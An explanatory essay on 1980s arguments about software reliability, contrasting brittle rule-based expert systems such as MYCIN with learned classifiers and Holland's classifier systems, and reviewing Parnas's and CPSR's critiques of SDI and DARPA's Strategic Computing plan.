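# Brittle rules, learned generalization and the 1980s arguments about software reliability

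## Rule-based and learned systems, and two ways to fail

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defense that could destroy nuclear missiles in flight. The resulting research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars. Software for such a defense would have had to track warheads and aim weapons at them within minutes, leaving people almost no time to step in. That October the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, published a plan called Strategic Computing for bringing artificial intelligence to the battlefield. Several computer scientists opposed one or both programs, arguing in part that software fails in situations its authors did not foresee.

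The artificial intelligence DARPA had in mind consisted largely of handwritten rules. Most of today's systems learn from examples instead, and researchers disagree about how this affects the old objection. Some think a system trained on enough varied examples copes far better with cases nobody planned for. Others reply that such a system still makes mistakes, and that its wrong answers look exactly like its right ones.

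### How an expert system works

A rule-based system is a program whose behavior comes from conditions and actions that people wrote. An expert system is a rule-based system that encodes the stated knowledge of human specialists in one field. The standard example is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers began in the early 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student, met regularly with two physicians, turned what they told him into rules, and showed them the conclusions those rules produced.

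*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a book on the project, divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and rules about the subject, mostly of the form "if A and B, then C". The inference engine is a general procedure that applies the rules. Suppose the rules are "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". In forward chaining, the engine starts from the data: given A it adds B, and given B it adds C. In backward chaining, MYCIN's main method, it starts from the goal, C. The rule for C needs B, and the rule for B needs A, so the program prompts the user for information about A. Both methods use the same logic, but a backward-chaining program gathers only data that bear on its goal.

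Industry used both methods. Campbell Soup had a backward-chaining program to find faults in the cookers that sterilize its cans, and the oil-services firm Schlumberger had a forward-chaining one to interpret the tilt of rock layers in boreholes. *Expert Systems*, the text of a museum exhibit from the mid-1980s, prints some of their rules. Under one of Campbell's, paraphrased, if the temperature at a certain cooling spray is off, the air signals to and from its controller are correct, and the valve is not open, then the valve is faulty.

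Rules like this are heuristics, or rules of thumb. An algorithm, as the MYCIN group used the term, always finds the right answer or establishes that there is none. Trying every combination on a safe with three dials is an algorithm, while listening for the tumblers to drop is a heuristic, which is much quicker but may fail. David Parnas, a software engineer who resigned from an SDI advisory panel in 1985, used the term "heuristic program" for a program that consists of such rules and so is not guaranteed to give the right answer.

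A MYCIN rule takes effect only if all its conditions hold. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe gave an example with three conditions: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic, then there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. MYCIN ignores the rule if any condition is false or if it cannot establish whether a condition is true.

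The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a measure of belief that runs from −1 (disproved) to +1 (proved). Certainty factors make the conditions somewhat less all-or-nothing. If the evidence has a certainty of 1.0 for the stain, 0.8 for the shape and 0.6 for aerobic growth, the engine takes the lowest value, 0.6, multiplies it by the rule's 0.8 and records the conclusion at 0.48. The certainty of the conclusion therefore falls with that of the weakest evidence. But a condition with a certainty of 0.2 or less, a threshold Shortliffe set by trial, counts as false, and the rule then contributes nothing, however strong the other evidence is.

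### What DARPA wanted from expert systems

DARPA and its critics agreed that conventional programs were inflexible. The main example in DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) is a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. In a recent conflict, the opposing side had the same radar and sent in its aircraft in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the midpoint of each group until it lost all four aircraft. The fix was logically simple, but the forces in the field could not program it. Engineers at home had to write and test new software and fly it out, which took several days. DARPA expected expert systems to ease such problems, because people can change a knowledge base quickly and the program can display the reasoning behind a decision.

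The plan named three applications: a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle-management system for an aircraft carrier group. DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. Expert systems then averaged 2,000 rules, and DARPA estimated that the vehicle would need about 6,500 for navigation and that battle management would need 20,000. The plan mentions missile defense as an extreme case, in which commanders would have to rely almost completely on automated systems. It discusses systems that learn from experience mainly as a future extension.

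Salisbury (2020) reports in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* that the program cost more than $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, and that its original AI goals had vanished by 1990. She also reports that systems built for one environment were hard to carry over to another, so that a vision system for driving could not be used in a factory. Brittleness is a different problem, in which a system's performance drops sharply on cases within its own field but just outside those its builders had considered. The pilots who split up over the horizon were deliberately attacking the radar's logic, whereas natural variation means differences between inputs that arise without anyone trying to fool the system, such as weather, wording or a new hospital.

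### How a learned system works

A learned system is a program whose behavior comes from parameters that a training procedure has fitted to examples. People choose the inputs, the form of the calculation and the examples, but not the values of the parameters.

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A simple one for pneumonia might have three inputs: fever, cough and low blood oxygen, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and turns the total z into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, large positive totals give probabilities near 1, and large negative totals give probabilities near 0.

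Training uses a file of past patients with their signs and eventual diagnoses. For each patient, the procedure compares p with the truth, 1 for pneumonia and 0 for none, and moves each weight by a small step in proportion to the error. Suppose the three weights are each 2, the bias is −3, and the next patient has a fever and a cough, normal oxygen and no pneumonia. The total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so p is 0.73 when it should be 0. With a step size of 0.1, the weights for fever and cough and the bias each drop by 0.073, and the same patient would now score 0.69. The oxygen weight does not change because this patient's oxygen input was 0. Over many patients, the weights settle near the values that make the recorded diagnoses most probable. Neural networks learn on the same principle, but they have millions or billions of parameters in successive layers, and people can seldom read a rule off any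 of them.

### One missing sign

A hand-written rule raises an alarm if fever, cough and low oxygen are all present. After training, the learned classifier has a weight of 2 for each sign and a bias of −3 (numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy).

| Signs present | Hand-written rule | Learned probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | alarm | 0.95 |
| 2 | nothing | 0.73 |
| 1 | nothing | 0.27 |
| 0 | nothing | 0.05 |

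Some people with pneumonia, especially older patients, have no fever. The rule misses them because one required sign is absent, however bad their cough and oxygen level are. The learned probability falls gradually as signs go missing. This is graceful degradation, meaning that performance declines in proportion to how far the input departs from familiar cases.

The contrast is less clear than it looks in the table. If the hospital raises an alarm whenever the learned system's output is above 0.5, that system also has a sharp cutoff, between two signs and one. A physician could have written the rule "any two of the three signs", which would raise exactly the same alarms. The original rule is brittle because it requires all three signs, which hand-written rules need not do. But to write the better rule, the physician must have thought of the patient without a fever. The learned classifier can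 handle that patient without anyone having thought of them, provided that the training file contained enough people with incomplete signs.

The classifier's score should also be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 73 in 100 patients who score 0.73 should turn out to have pneumonia. If the classifier is moved from a hospital ward to a walk-in clinic in the cold season, patients with the same two signs will have pneumonia much less often, but the output will still be 0.73. This difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

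The training file can also be misleading. Suppose the intensive care unit, where most of the pneumonia patients were, used one brand of thermometer, and the brand was among the inputs. The procedure would give the brand a large weight, and the classifier would do well until it was used in a hospital with a different brand. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means relying on a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general.

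### A broken thermometer

If the classifier takes a temperature T in degrees Celsius instead of a yes or no for fever, training might produce the fever score 1/(1 + e^(−2(T − 38))). This score is 0.12 at 37 °C, 0.50 at 38 °C and 0.88 at 39 °C, which is reasonable. But if a broken thermometer reads 45 °C, the score is above 0.999999.

The score depends only on how far T is above 38, and it approaches 1 as T rises. The formula doesn't account for which temperatures were in the training file, so the reading least like any in that file gets the highest confidence.

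The hand-written rule "If T is at least 38, conclude fever" is just as wrong when it relies on the broken thermometer. Both are silent failures, meaning that the wrong output looks like a normal one. (In fault-tolerant computing, a "silent" component is one that stops sending anything, which is nearly the opposite.) A visible failure is apparent when it happens, through a stop, an error message or a refusal.

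Somebody has to write a range check, such as "if T is above 43, report a faulty thermometer", to make this failure visible. The check works equally well in front of the learned score or the rule. MYCIN had related checks. Each item of patient data had a description of the expected answers. When a physician typed something else, the program tried synonyms and spelling corrections. If those failed, it reported that it did not recognize the response, displayed some sample answers and repeated the question. For a numerical item, though, the description Shortliffe gives specifies only a number and its usual unit, so a temperature of 45 would have met it.

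CLIPS, a language for rule-based systems that NASA developed in the 1980s, also leaves it to the programmer to limit a value's range. The programmer can declare a minimum and a maximum, according to the manual page *Range Attribute*. If the programmer declares neither, the permitted range is minus infinity to plus infinity, as *Getting the Numeric Range for a Slot* shows.

A range check also catches only the faults its author anticipated. If the thermometer sticks at 37 °C while the patient's temperature is 40 °C, the reading passes the check, the rule detects no fever, and the learned model gives a low score of 0.12.

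Abstention, which means declining to answer or handing the case to a person, has a similar gap when it depends on the system's own confidence. A hospital might send every patient with a score between 0.2 and 0.8 to a physician. The physician would then review the patient with two signs out of three, who scored 0.73, but not the 45 °C reading, because its score is at the very end of the scale.

How abruptly a system's performance falls is therefore separate from whether the system shows that it has failed. The pneumonia rule is both brittle and silent, because it misses a patient outright when fever is absent, and the missing alarm looks the same as it would for a healthy person. MYCIN failed just as abruptly when given an answer outside its vocabulary, but the physician at the keyboard could see what had happened. A learned score can degrade gradually when a sign is missing and still be silently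 wrong when an instrument is broken.

DARPA's radar story shows why the difference matters in practice. The radar failed abruptly in front of its operators, who saw four tracks disappear and could report the problem, so a repair arrived within days. If the radar had kept displaying four steady tracks in the wrong places, nobody in the field would have had a reason to report a problem.

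## The 1980s case that programs fail outside the cases their authors foresaw

The engineers who repaired DARPA's radar had several days to write and test their new software. Nobody would have had that time during a missile attack, which was one of the main reasons David Parnas thought no one could ever trust software for SDI. Parnas (1985) gave his reasons in eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, which he submitted with his letter of resignation on June 28, 1985. He had worked on software engineering for more than 20 years, over eight of them on real-time software for military aircraft, and had not previously objected to defense work.

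Several of the essays discuss unforeseen cases, but their arguments differ. Parnas thought that all software was prone to surprises, that SDI would remove the usual ways of finding them, and that rules taken from human experts would make the problem worse.

### Software without continuity

Buyers can normally expect a finished, tested engineering product to work, but software usually reaches its users with serious bugs, even when very good programmers wrote it. In his first essay, Parnas traces the difference to mathematics. An analog system, such as a simple electrical circuit, follows continuous functions, so within its operating range a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. An engineer who tests it at one setting therefore learns roughly how it will behave at nearby settings.

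Digital systems move between separate states, and engineers could test every state when there were only a few. Computer hardware has an enormous number of states, but manufacturers build it from many copies of small circuits and can test each kind of circuit exhaustively. Programmers seldom have a good reason to make software that repetitive, and it has far more states than the irregular parts of the hardware.

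Suppose a tracking program treats two radar echoes as one aircraft if they are less than 200 meters apart, and otherwise as two. Its output changes between 199 and 201 meters, so a test at 150 meters does not show what happens at 201. A programmer can easily check one such comparison, but a program with 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2^100 combinations, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Checking a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

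The argument is that a large program has too many states for anyone to test them all, and that its behavior in one state is a poor guide to its behavior in another. So no practical amount of testing can rule out unexpected behavior. Parnas concluded that this was a fundamental difference between software and other kinds of engineering, and that better technology would not remove it.

He considered two remedies. One was to divide a program into small modules and analyze each one completely, but real systems have many modules, and people cannot keep track of all the conditions that arise when the modules interact. The other was to use logic to describe functions that are not continuous, but the resulting expressions were often harder to understand than the program itself.

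One weakness of the argument is that continuity alone does not guarantee that small changes in input have small effects. If the 2 in the earlier fever score is replaced with 1,000, the formula becomes 1/(1 + e^(−1000(T − 38))). This function is still continuous, but it rises from 0.00005 at 37.99 °C to 0.99995 at 38.01 °C, which is a jump for practical purposes. An engineer needs a limit on how steeply the output can change. The analog systems Parnas had in mind have such a limit within their normal operating range, but a program made of continuous arithmetic, as a neural network typically is, does not automatically have a useful one.

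This argument applies to a payroll program as well as an expert system, because it doesn't depend on rules of thumb. A program can fail even if its authors considered every condition separately, because they may have missed a combination. When a computer does several things at once, the order of events adds further combinations. Parnas's example was a space shuttle launch that failed to start because the computers' operations happened to occur in the wrong order.

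### No rehearsal and no repair

Parnas argued that many large programs are useful, despite the surprises they all contain, because programming is a craft of trial and error. People write a program without expecting it to be right, then spend at least as much time testing and correcting it as they spent writing it. The company releases it once the rate of new errors found in testing drops to a level managers accept. Users find more errors and learn to avoid them until somebody fixes the program.

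The armed forces relied on the same process. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter to change software, and the trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Even a minor change to an aircraft's software required extensive ground tests and then flights in near-battle conditions, and some bugs still appeared only in combat.

Nobody could have staged a realistic nuclear attack to test an SDI system, and during a real one the programmers would have had no time to find and correct a fault. Parnas also pointed out that the programmers would not know the characteristics of the targets. Software that aims weapons relies on assumptions about its targets to determine how often to sample the sensors and which signals to filter out as noise. The enemy could build missiles and decoys with characteristics different from those assumed, or change some of them on the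 day of the attack.

Other engineers hoped to design a system that would keep working at reduced capacity when parts of it failed. This "fail-soft" design is a form of graceful degradation, and Parnas had seen it succeed only under four conditions. Past experience has to show which failures are likely, the failures have to be rare and independent of one another, the system needs spare capacity, and a late answer must do no lasting harm. He thought SDI met none of them. If three identical computers each fail one time in 100, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. That calculation does not hold if an attacker can destroy all three with the same weapon.

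He concluded that we would "never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded," but he did not claim to have proved that the defense would fail. His objection would have applied even to a system that happened to work, since nobody could have known beforehand that it would.

### Rules collected from experts

Some people hoped that artificial intelligence would supply what ordinary programming lacked. In his fifth essay, Parnas complained that the term covered two different things. He distrusted the one he called AI-2, which meant programs that, like MYCIN, run on rules of thumb taken from human experts.

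Parnas argued that such rules turn out to be "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate", and that developers add another rule whenever they find a case the existing ones do not handle. He inferred that the resulting program would be poorly understood and its behavior hard to predict, and concluded that "One never knows when the program will fail."

In an invented example, a program has the rule "if an object in space is hot, it is a warhead". The developers then find a hot, tumbling rocket fragment and add "unless it is tumbling". Later they learn of a warhead that tumbles slowly, so they add an exception to the exception. Each patch corrects the case that prompted it but also changes the answer for other objects that nobody has checked. After several hundred patches, the developers have to run the program to find out how it will classify a new object.

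This argument combines two complaints. One is that the rules have gaps, which makes the program brittle. The other is that nobody understands the program any more, which can happen to any program that people patch for long enough. Parnas wrote that he trusted heuristic programs even less than unstructured conventional ones, so he saw a difference of degree between expert systems and other bad software.

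Parnas supported the first complaint with his own experience. Whenever he examined an AI-2 researcher's claims, he found that the heuristics handled a few obvious cases but did not work in general. The researcher would demonstrate the program on those cases and describe the rest as future extensions, which never appeared. Parnas was no more impressed by the expert system for configuring VAX computers, which everyone cited as a practical success. The essay gives no figures and names no other programs, so it is an experienced engineer's testimony and does not measure how often such programs failed.

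Expert systems take their rules from human experts, and Parnas also asked whether anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. If nobody could, no expert could supply the rules.

### Common sense that nobody can write down

Unlike SDI, DARPA's Strategic Computing plan was explicitly a plan for artificial intelligence. Its most thorough critics included Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). In February 1985 they published an assessment of the plan in the main magazine for computing professionals, and *Computers and People* reprinted it that spring as *The "Strategic Computing Plan": An Assessment*.

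DARPA reasoned that faster battles required more reliance on computers, but that existing computers were too inflexible for unpredictable situations. People were flexible, but could not keep up without help from computers. DARPA therefore proposed a new generation of computers that could adapt to enemy behavior nobody had anticipated. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman replied that DARPA had offered no argument for expecting computers to do this.

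Ornstein, Smith and Suchman began with what people do when plans go wrong. If you give a friend directions to your house, you do not explain what to do about a fallen tree, an accident or a flat tire. Your friend will draw on a lifetime of experience to cope. Neither of you can say in advance which part of it will be relevant, and people usually do not notice that they are using it. For these reasons, they argued, attempts to write common sense down as rules cannot succeed. Expert systems therefore lacked the common sense of a small child, and unexpected events, which by DARPA's account make up most of war, were "liable to trigger anomalous reactions".

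The argument is strongest against programs that depend on people stating what they know. If people don't notice that they have the relevant knowledge, even a patient interviewer can't get them to state it. But this premise doesn't rule out a program acquiring the same knowledge without anyone stating it, as children do.

The three critics wrote that the problem they saw in expert systems arises "in any computer system", and that every such system responds appropriately only to a limited range of situations, "whether or not it incorporates AI". The point about fallen trees cannot support a claim this broad. Their evidence for the broader claim was the record of American missile-warning computers, which had raised false alarms for causes as different as a rising moon and a failed chip. Those incidents show that ordinary systems could react badly to events their designers had not considered,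 but not why every possible system must.

People with judgment had caught those alarms, and the critics stressed that so far there had always been time to do so. They thought modern weapons were removing that safeguard. More powerful weapons make a mistake more harmful, faster ones leave less time to correct it, and planners work increasingly far from the events they are planning for. There might then be no way to make reliable decisions "with computers or with humans". This would be true even if computers had perfect common sense, because a person with common sense can also make the wrong decision in five minutes.

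Some officials claimed much more for computers. The critics quoted a newspaper report of a Senate hearing in April 1984, at which Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake. Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake."

### Blind spots

Parnas attributed the gaps in expert systems to poor rules. Peter Denning, a computer scientist at a research institute at NASA's Ames Research Center, thought gaps would remain however good the rules were. Denning (1988), in *Blindness in Designing Intelligent Systems*, used a distinction that Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores had drawn from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. People mostly act without thinking about what they are doing, and reflect only when something interrupts them. An observer's description of what they did comes afterward and leaves some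 of it out.

The rules of an expert system are descriptions of this kind. A designer who works only from descriptions cannot see what they omit, so the program will miss important cases and behave inappropriately in new situations. Denning added that this was why people in the field often called expert systems brittle. He also cited Winograd's comparison of expert systems to a bureaucracy, which cannot adapt when circumstances change.

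Denning distinguished two kinds of ignorance. There are things we know we do not know, and we have ways of finding them out. There are also things we are unaware of and have no words for. Programs are written in words, so a designer cannot write a procedure for a case of the second kind. Denning's example was a medical expert system built before anyone understood the immune system. It would have failed to recognize any disease that involves immunity. Researchers could eventually notice the gap and explain the new phenomena, but the program could not.

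Denning's alternative was to have machines learn. A designer building a baseball-playing robot will naturally try to calculate the ball's path and a swing to meet it. Professional players describe hitting a home run differently, saying, for instance, that the ball was just hanging in the air, and no designer can turn that into a rule. He proposed a robot that swings at pitches, watches the results and gradually builds up a repertoire. He reported that speech-recognition researchers were already making progress this way. Their newer programs learned from examples of encoded speech, after earlier ones had failed to find rules for converting speech signals into text.

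Denning's argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that people write the rules, and he expected much of the problem to disappear if they didn't. The robot example supports him well because the robot gets the result of every swing immediately. The medical example supports him less, because a program that learned from old patient records, in which physicians had entered only the diagnoses known at the time, would have no immune disease to choose either. It might group some puzzling patients together, which a set of rules would not do, but somebody would still have to recognize what the group meant.

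### Doubts inside the field

Some AI researchers had doubts too. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel discussion at the main American conference on artificial intelligence in 1984. Drew McDermott, a Yale researcher, opened it by imagining that within five years the Strategic Computing program would collapse and the field would lose its funding, though he did not think this likely. Roger Schank, also of Yale, described meeting a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies and believed that an expert system contained everything a person knew. When Schank told him that nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were.

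A year later, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Los Angeles held a panel called *Expert Systems: How Far Can They Go?* Winograd, of Stanford, chaired it. The other speakers were Stuart Dreyfus of Berkeley, Randall Davis of MIT, and Brian Smith of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, who had written the assessment of Strategic Computing with Ornstein and Suchman. *AI Magazine* published the transcript in 1989, and the abstract of *Expert Systems: How Far Can They Go? Part One* misdates the session to that year. The panel raised the question of limits with the people who were building these systems.

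Jon Jacky writes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that his June 1985 article in *The Atlantic* was probably the first in a popular publication to explain that software would be a serious problem for SDI. The article treated artificial intelligence and software reliability as separate subjects. His chapter on Strategic Computing in *Computers in Battle* (1987) dealt with the politics of the program and the extravagant predictions its supporters made. Like Schank's story, the chapter is more relevant to whether people should have believed those predictions than to how programs fail.

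### What the defenders answered

DARPA had stressed how quickly people could change a knowledge base, and researchers who built expert systems argued that a program could apply explicit knowledge to a wider range of tasks. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik's *Expert Systems: Perils and Promise* (1986) acknowledges that conventional programs also embody knowledge, as a payroll program does of accounting and taxes, but their programmers have already decided how the knowledge will be used and built those decisions into the code. If overtime pay is a separate rule rather than a line in the pay calculation, other parts of the program can also use it to explain a payslip or to warn a manager that a shift will be expensive.

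This is a reasonable reply to the claim that expert systems were more rigid than the software they replaced. It doesn't answer Ornstein, Smith and Suchman, because someone has to state knowledge before a program can hold it explicitly. The authors also admitted that the line between explicit and implicit knowledge was imprecise.

Another defense appears in Denning's account of the view he opposed. Supporters of that view held that intelligent behavior comes from combining symbols in patterns that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. This corrects the cruder criticism that a program can handle only the situations its authors listed. Suppose a medical program has 20 rules, each about a different sign that a patient may or may not have. The program can deal with 2^20 combinations, more than a million, and its authors will have thought about very few of them individually. But they must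 still foresee which facts matter. If the decisive fact is that the patient has just returned from a region with an unfamiliar disease, and no rule mentions travel, no combination of the rules will help.

Supporters also suggested putting the rules of many successful expert systems into one database, so that the rules could combine in still more ways. Denning replied that combining known solutions could not remove a blind spot they all shared. Others hoped to build programs that would discover their own gaps and add the missing rules. Denning thought this assumed the point in dispute, that rules can describe how people invent new ideas. Neither side had a test that could settle the matter at the time.

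John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and a founder of artificial intelligence, defended SDI on other grounds in his notes *Computing for SDI* (1985). He disagreed with Parnas and CPSR that nobody could debug the software. He did not claim to know whether the sensors and weapons would work, but he wrote that no law of computer science ruled out verifying even the most complex programs.

Parnas had not appealed to such a law. His seventh essay had discussed verification, meaning a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The proofs he had seen concerned programs of well under 500 lines, and in 20 years he had come across only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure. His main objection, which would apply to a proof of any length, was that nobody could write a trustworthy specification for a battle against unknown weapons.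 A verified program might therefore meet its specification and still miss the warheads.

Supporters of SDI also proposed testing the software in simulated battles harsher than a real attack. These tests would have exposed many bugs, but the people who wrote the simulation would have had to guess what the enemy's decoys looked like. If they guessed wrong, the defense could pass every test and still fail in a real attack.

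### Which arguments depended on brittle rules

The table sorts the arguments by the assumptions they depend on. Arguments that assume rule-based brittleness lose their force if a program can acquire knowledge without people writing it down as rules. Arguments that assume only discontinuity apply to any large program whose behavior can change abruptly between similar cases. The remaining arguments would be just as strong against a program with neither property.

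| What the argument needs | Argument | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based brittleness | Rules taken from experts are incomplete, and developers patch them case by case | Parnas |
| Rule-based brittleness | Nobody can write down common sense, so expert systems react badly to unexpected events | Ornstein, Smith and Suchman |
| Rule-based brittleness | Rules are an observer's descriptions and have blind spots their authors cannot see | Denning |
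| Only discontinuity | Software has too many states to test, and one state is a poor guide to the next | Parnas |
| Only discontinuity | When computers do several things at once, events can occur in more orders than anyone can check | Parnas |
| Neither | Nobody can test the system realistically before a war | Parnas |
| Neither | Nobody can repair the system during the war | Parnas |
| Neither | The designers do not know the enemy's weapons and decoys, so they cannot write a reliable specification | Parnas |
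| Neither | No human expert can reliably tell warheads from decoys | Parnas |
| Neither | People have no time to catch a mistake | Ornstein, Smith and Suchman |
| Neither | Every computer system responds appropriately only to a limited range of situations | Ornstein, Smith and Suchman |

Some of these arguments are hard to place. The one about unknown weapons concerns unforeseen cases but does not depend on brittle rules. For example, a program might predict where a missile will be a second from now and search for it within a certain distance of that point. If a new missile accelerates faster than the designers assumed, it will be outside the search area and the program will lose it, even if the prediction is smooth arithmetic with no rules of thumb.

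The last row is there for a similar reason. The learned fever score in the earlier example was continuous, but it still indicated a fever with near certainty when a broken thermometer read 45 °C. A program can therefore be reliable only within a limited range of inputs even if its behavior never changes abruptly. The objection about human experts applies only to programs that copy them, but it concerns a lack of knowledge, so it would hold even if those programs degraded gracefully.

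### Was brittleness incidental?

On one reading of this record, the brittleness of expert systems was incidental to the critics' case. The structure of Parnas's essays best supports this reading. His essay on why the SDI software would be untrustworthy draws a consequence from each of six characteristics of the system, including its size and strict deadlines, and none of the six concerns artificial intelligence. The later essay on AI has the narrower purpose of rejecting a proposed solution, and the argument against SDI would be complete without it.

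Other accounts from 1985 also describe a dispute about software reliability. McCarthy's *Statement on SDI* (1985) quotes the magazine *Science* as reporting that Parnas blamed "inherent limitations in software reliability". At a debate at MIT that autumn, according to Bowyer in *Video Review*, Parnas argued that it was "absolutely impossible for us to know it would work when needed." In *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (1985), published in *Scientific American*, Herbert Lin examined whether anyone could develop reliable software for such a defense. McCarthy's reply to Parnas was also about verification. He was one of the best-known AI researchers in the country, and he might have been expected to defend expert systems if the dispute had been mainly about them.

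This reading is convincing for SDI but fits the argument over Strategic Computing much less well. In Strategic Computing, DARPA proposed to build expert systems and promised that they would cope with situations nobody had anticipated. The claim that they could not was therefore central, and the critics based it mainly on the argument from common sense. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman added that the problem affected all computer systems, but they gave much less support for that. Denning's argument depends even more on rules being brittle, since he recommended learning as the solution.

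A critic of both programs could thus have changed his mind about Strategic Computing alone if somebody had shown in 1985 that a machine could learn common sense from examples. The case against Strategic Computing would have lost its main technical premise, although the worry about having too little time to correct mistakes would have remained. Parnas could have accepted the result and still asked how anyone proposed to test the machine against a Soviet attack.

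### The exception for statistical methods

Parnas rejected only some of what people called artificial intelligence. His other category, AI-1, covered any use of computers for problems that previously required human intelligence, whatever the method. He gave speech recognition as an example. A program that recognizes speech with Bayesian mathematics and without rules of thumb belongs to AI-1, not AI-2.

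To decide which word somebody said, such a program multiplies two probabilities for each candidate word, one for how common the word is and one for how likely the recorded sound would be if that were the word. Suppose a recording could be "ship" or "chip". The sound fits "chip" slightly better, with a probability of 0.04 against 0.03, but "ship" is four times as common in the program's material, at 0.004 against 0.001. The products are 0.00012 for "ship" and 0.00004 for "chip", so the program chooses "ship" at odds of three to one. No expert has supplied a rule for telling the two words apart, and in practice the probabilities come from collections of recordings and text.

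Parnas wrote that the best AI-1 work he had seen did not use heuristics. The researchers studied a problem and its physical and logical constraints, as other engineers do, instead of imitating the way people say they solve it. But he saw nothing in AI-1 that would solve the SDI problem, and most of the work was specific to one problem and hard to transfer to another. His complaint that rules taken from experts are incomplete was therefore not about statistical programs, though in a 2017 article he did criticize programs that learn.

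Like Parnas, Denning used speech recognition to show what was wrong with rules, but they explained its progress differently. Denning thought the newer programs worked better because they learned from examples. Parnas credited researchers who had understood the problem and chosen suitable mathematics for it. A program that learns from a million recordings, and whose designers know little about speech, would fit only Denning's explanation.

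## The case that learning from examples removes the brittleness

When Denning recommended learning in 1988, other researchers had already spent years working on programs that learn. Several agreed with the critics that expert systems were brittle. They blamed the practice of collecting rules from people, and thought programs that learned from examples would do better.

The most modest proposal still relied on human experts. Donald Michie's *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* reviewed programs that extract knowledge from experts' decisions on example cases. A physician who cannot explain how she recognizes pneumonia can still sort 200 patient files into two piles, and a program can then search for rules that produce the same piles. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had argued that people cannot state everything they know. This method doesn't require them to, although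 the program learns only from the files somebody chose to include.

### Holland's classifier systems

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, went further and had the program invent its own rules. He stated his aim in the title of a 1986 chapter, *Escaping Brittleness*. The same year, he and his coauthors wrote in the book *Induction* that such systems could perform and learn without the "brittleness" of most expert systems.

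Holland and Burks, in the patent *Adaptive computing system capable of learning and discovery* (1987), called each rule a classifier and each string of 0s and 1s that a rule reads or writes a message. (The pneumonia classifier described earlier was a whole program, whereas these are single rules.) Bull and Kovacs, in *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, explain the 1986 design in detail. It starts with random rules and repeats these steps:

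1. The system reads its situation as a message, such as 101, and compares it with the condition of every rule. A condition may contain the symbol #, which matches either digit, so 1#1 matches both 101 and 111.
2. Each matching rule makes a bid. The bid is the rule's fitness, a running measure of its past earnings, multiplied by its specificity, which is the proportion of its symbols that are not #, and by a constant well below 1. The system then picks a rule by lottery, with better odds for higher bids, and carries out its action.
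3. The winner's bid goes to the rules that won on the previous step. If the environment gives a reward, the winner receives it. Holland compared the rules to middlemen, who pay their suppliers and collect from their customers.
4. From time to time, a genetic algorithm copies two rules, favoring those with high fitness, and changes symbols at random or swaps the ends of the two copies. If it cuts 000:000 and 111:111 after the second digit (the condition comes before the colon and the action after it), it gets 001:111 and 110:000. The new rules replace two existing ones, usually weak ones.

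Suppose the constant is 0.1, and the rules 1#1 and 1## both match the message and each have a fitness of 60. Counting only the conditions, the first has a specificity of 2/3 and bids 4, while the second has a specificity of 1/3 and bids 2, so the first will act about two times in three. If it acts and earns a reward of 10, it gives up its bid of 4 and its fitness rises from 60 to 66. The rule that acted before it gains that 4, even though its own action earned no reward.

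Nobody has to list the situations a classifier system will meet. The # in a rule such as 1#1 matches either bit, so a rule that gained its fitness on 101 also applies the first time 111 turns up. Because a specific rule outbids a general one of equal fitness, the system can keep a general rule as a default and add exceptions to it. In *A New Approach to Encoding Actions in Classifier Systems*, Booker quotes Holland's description of categorization as "the system's major weapon for combating the environment's perpetual novelty" and adds that research had concentrated on generalizing over inputs and neglected actions.

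Parnas had complained that developers of expert systems added a rule whenever they found a case the old rules did not handle. Holland's system automates that process, and some of the rules it adds are random. But a rule keeps its fitness only if it keeps leading to rewards, so a bad rule eventually loses its influence. This works only if rewards come often and mistakes do little harm, and a missile defense would have met neither condition.

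Researchers had trouble getting the full system to perform as Holland had envisaged, for reasons partly reviewed by Bull and Kovacs, and interest waned. In 1989 Robert Smith and Manuel Valenzuela-Rendon mathematically modeled a small system on three logical tasks. It used all 18 possible rules with a two-symbol condition and a one-digit action. The ordinary genetic algorithm converged on the rules that earned the most and lost others that the tasks needed. When similar rules had to share their rewards, the system kept a complete set on two of the tasks. Limiting which rules could combine let it keep a complete set on the third task, but it then lost the complete set on one of the others.

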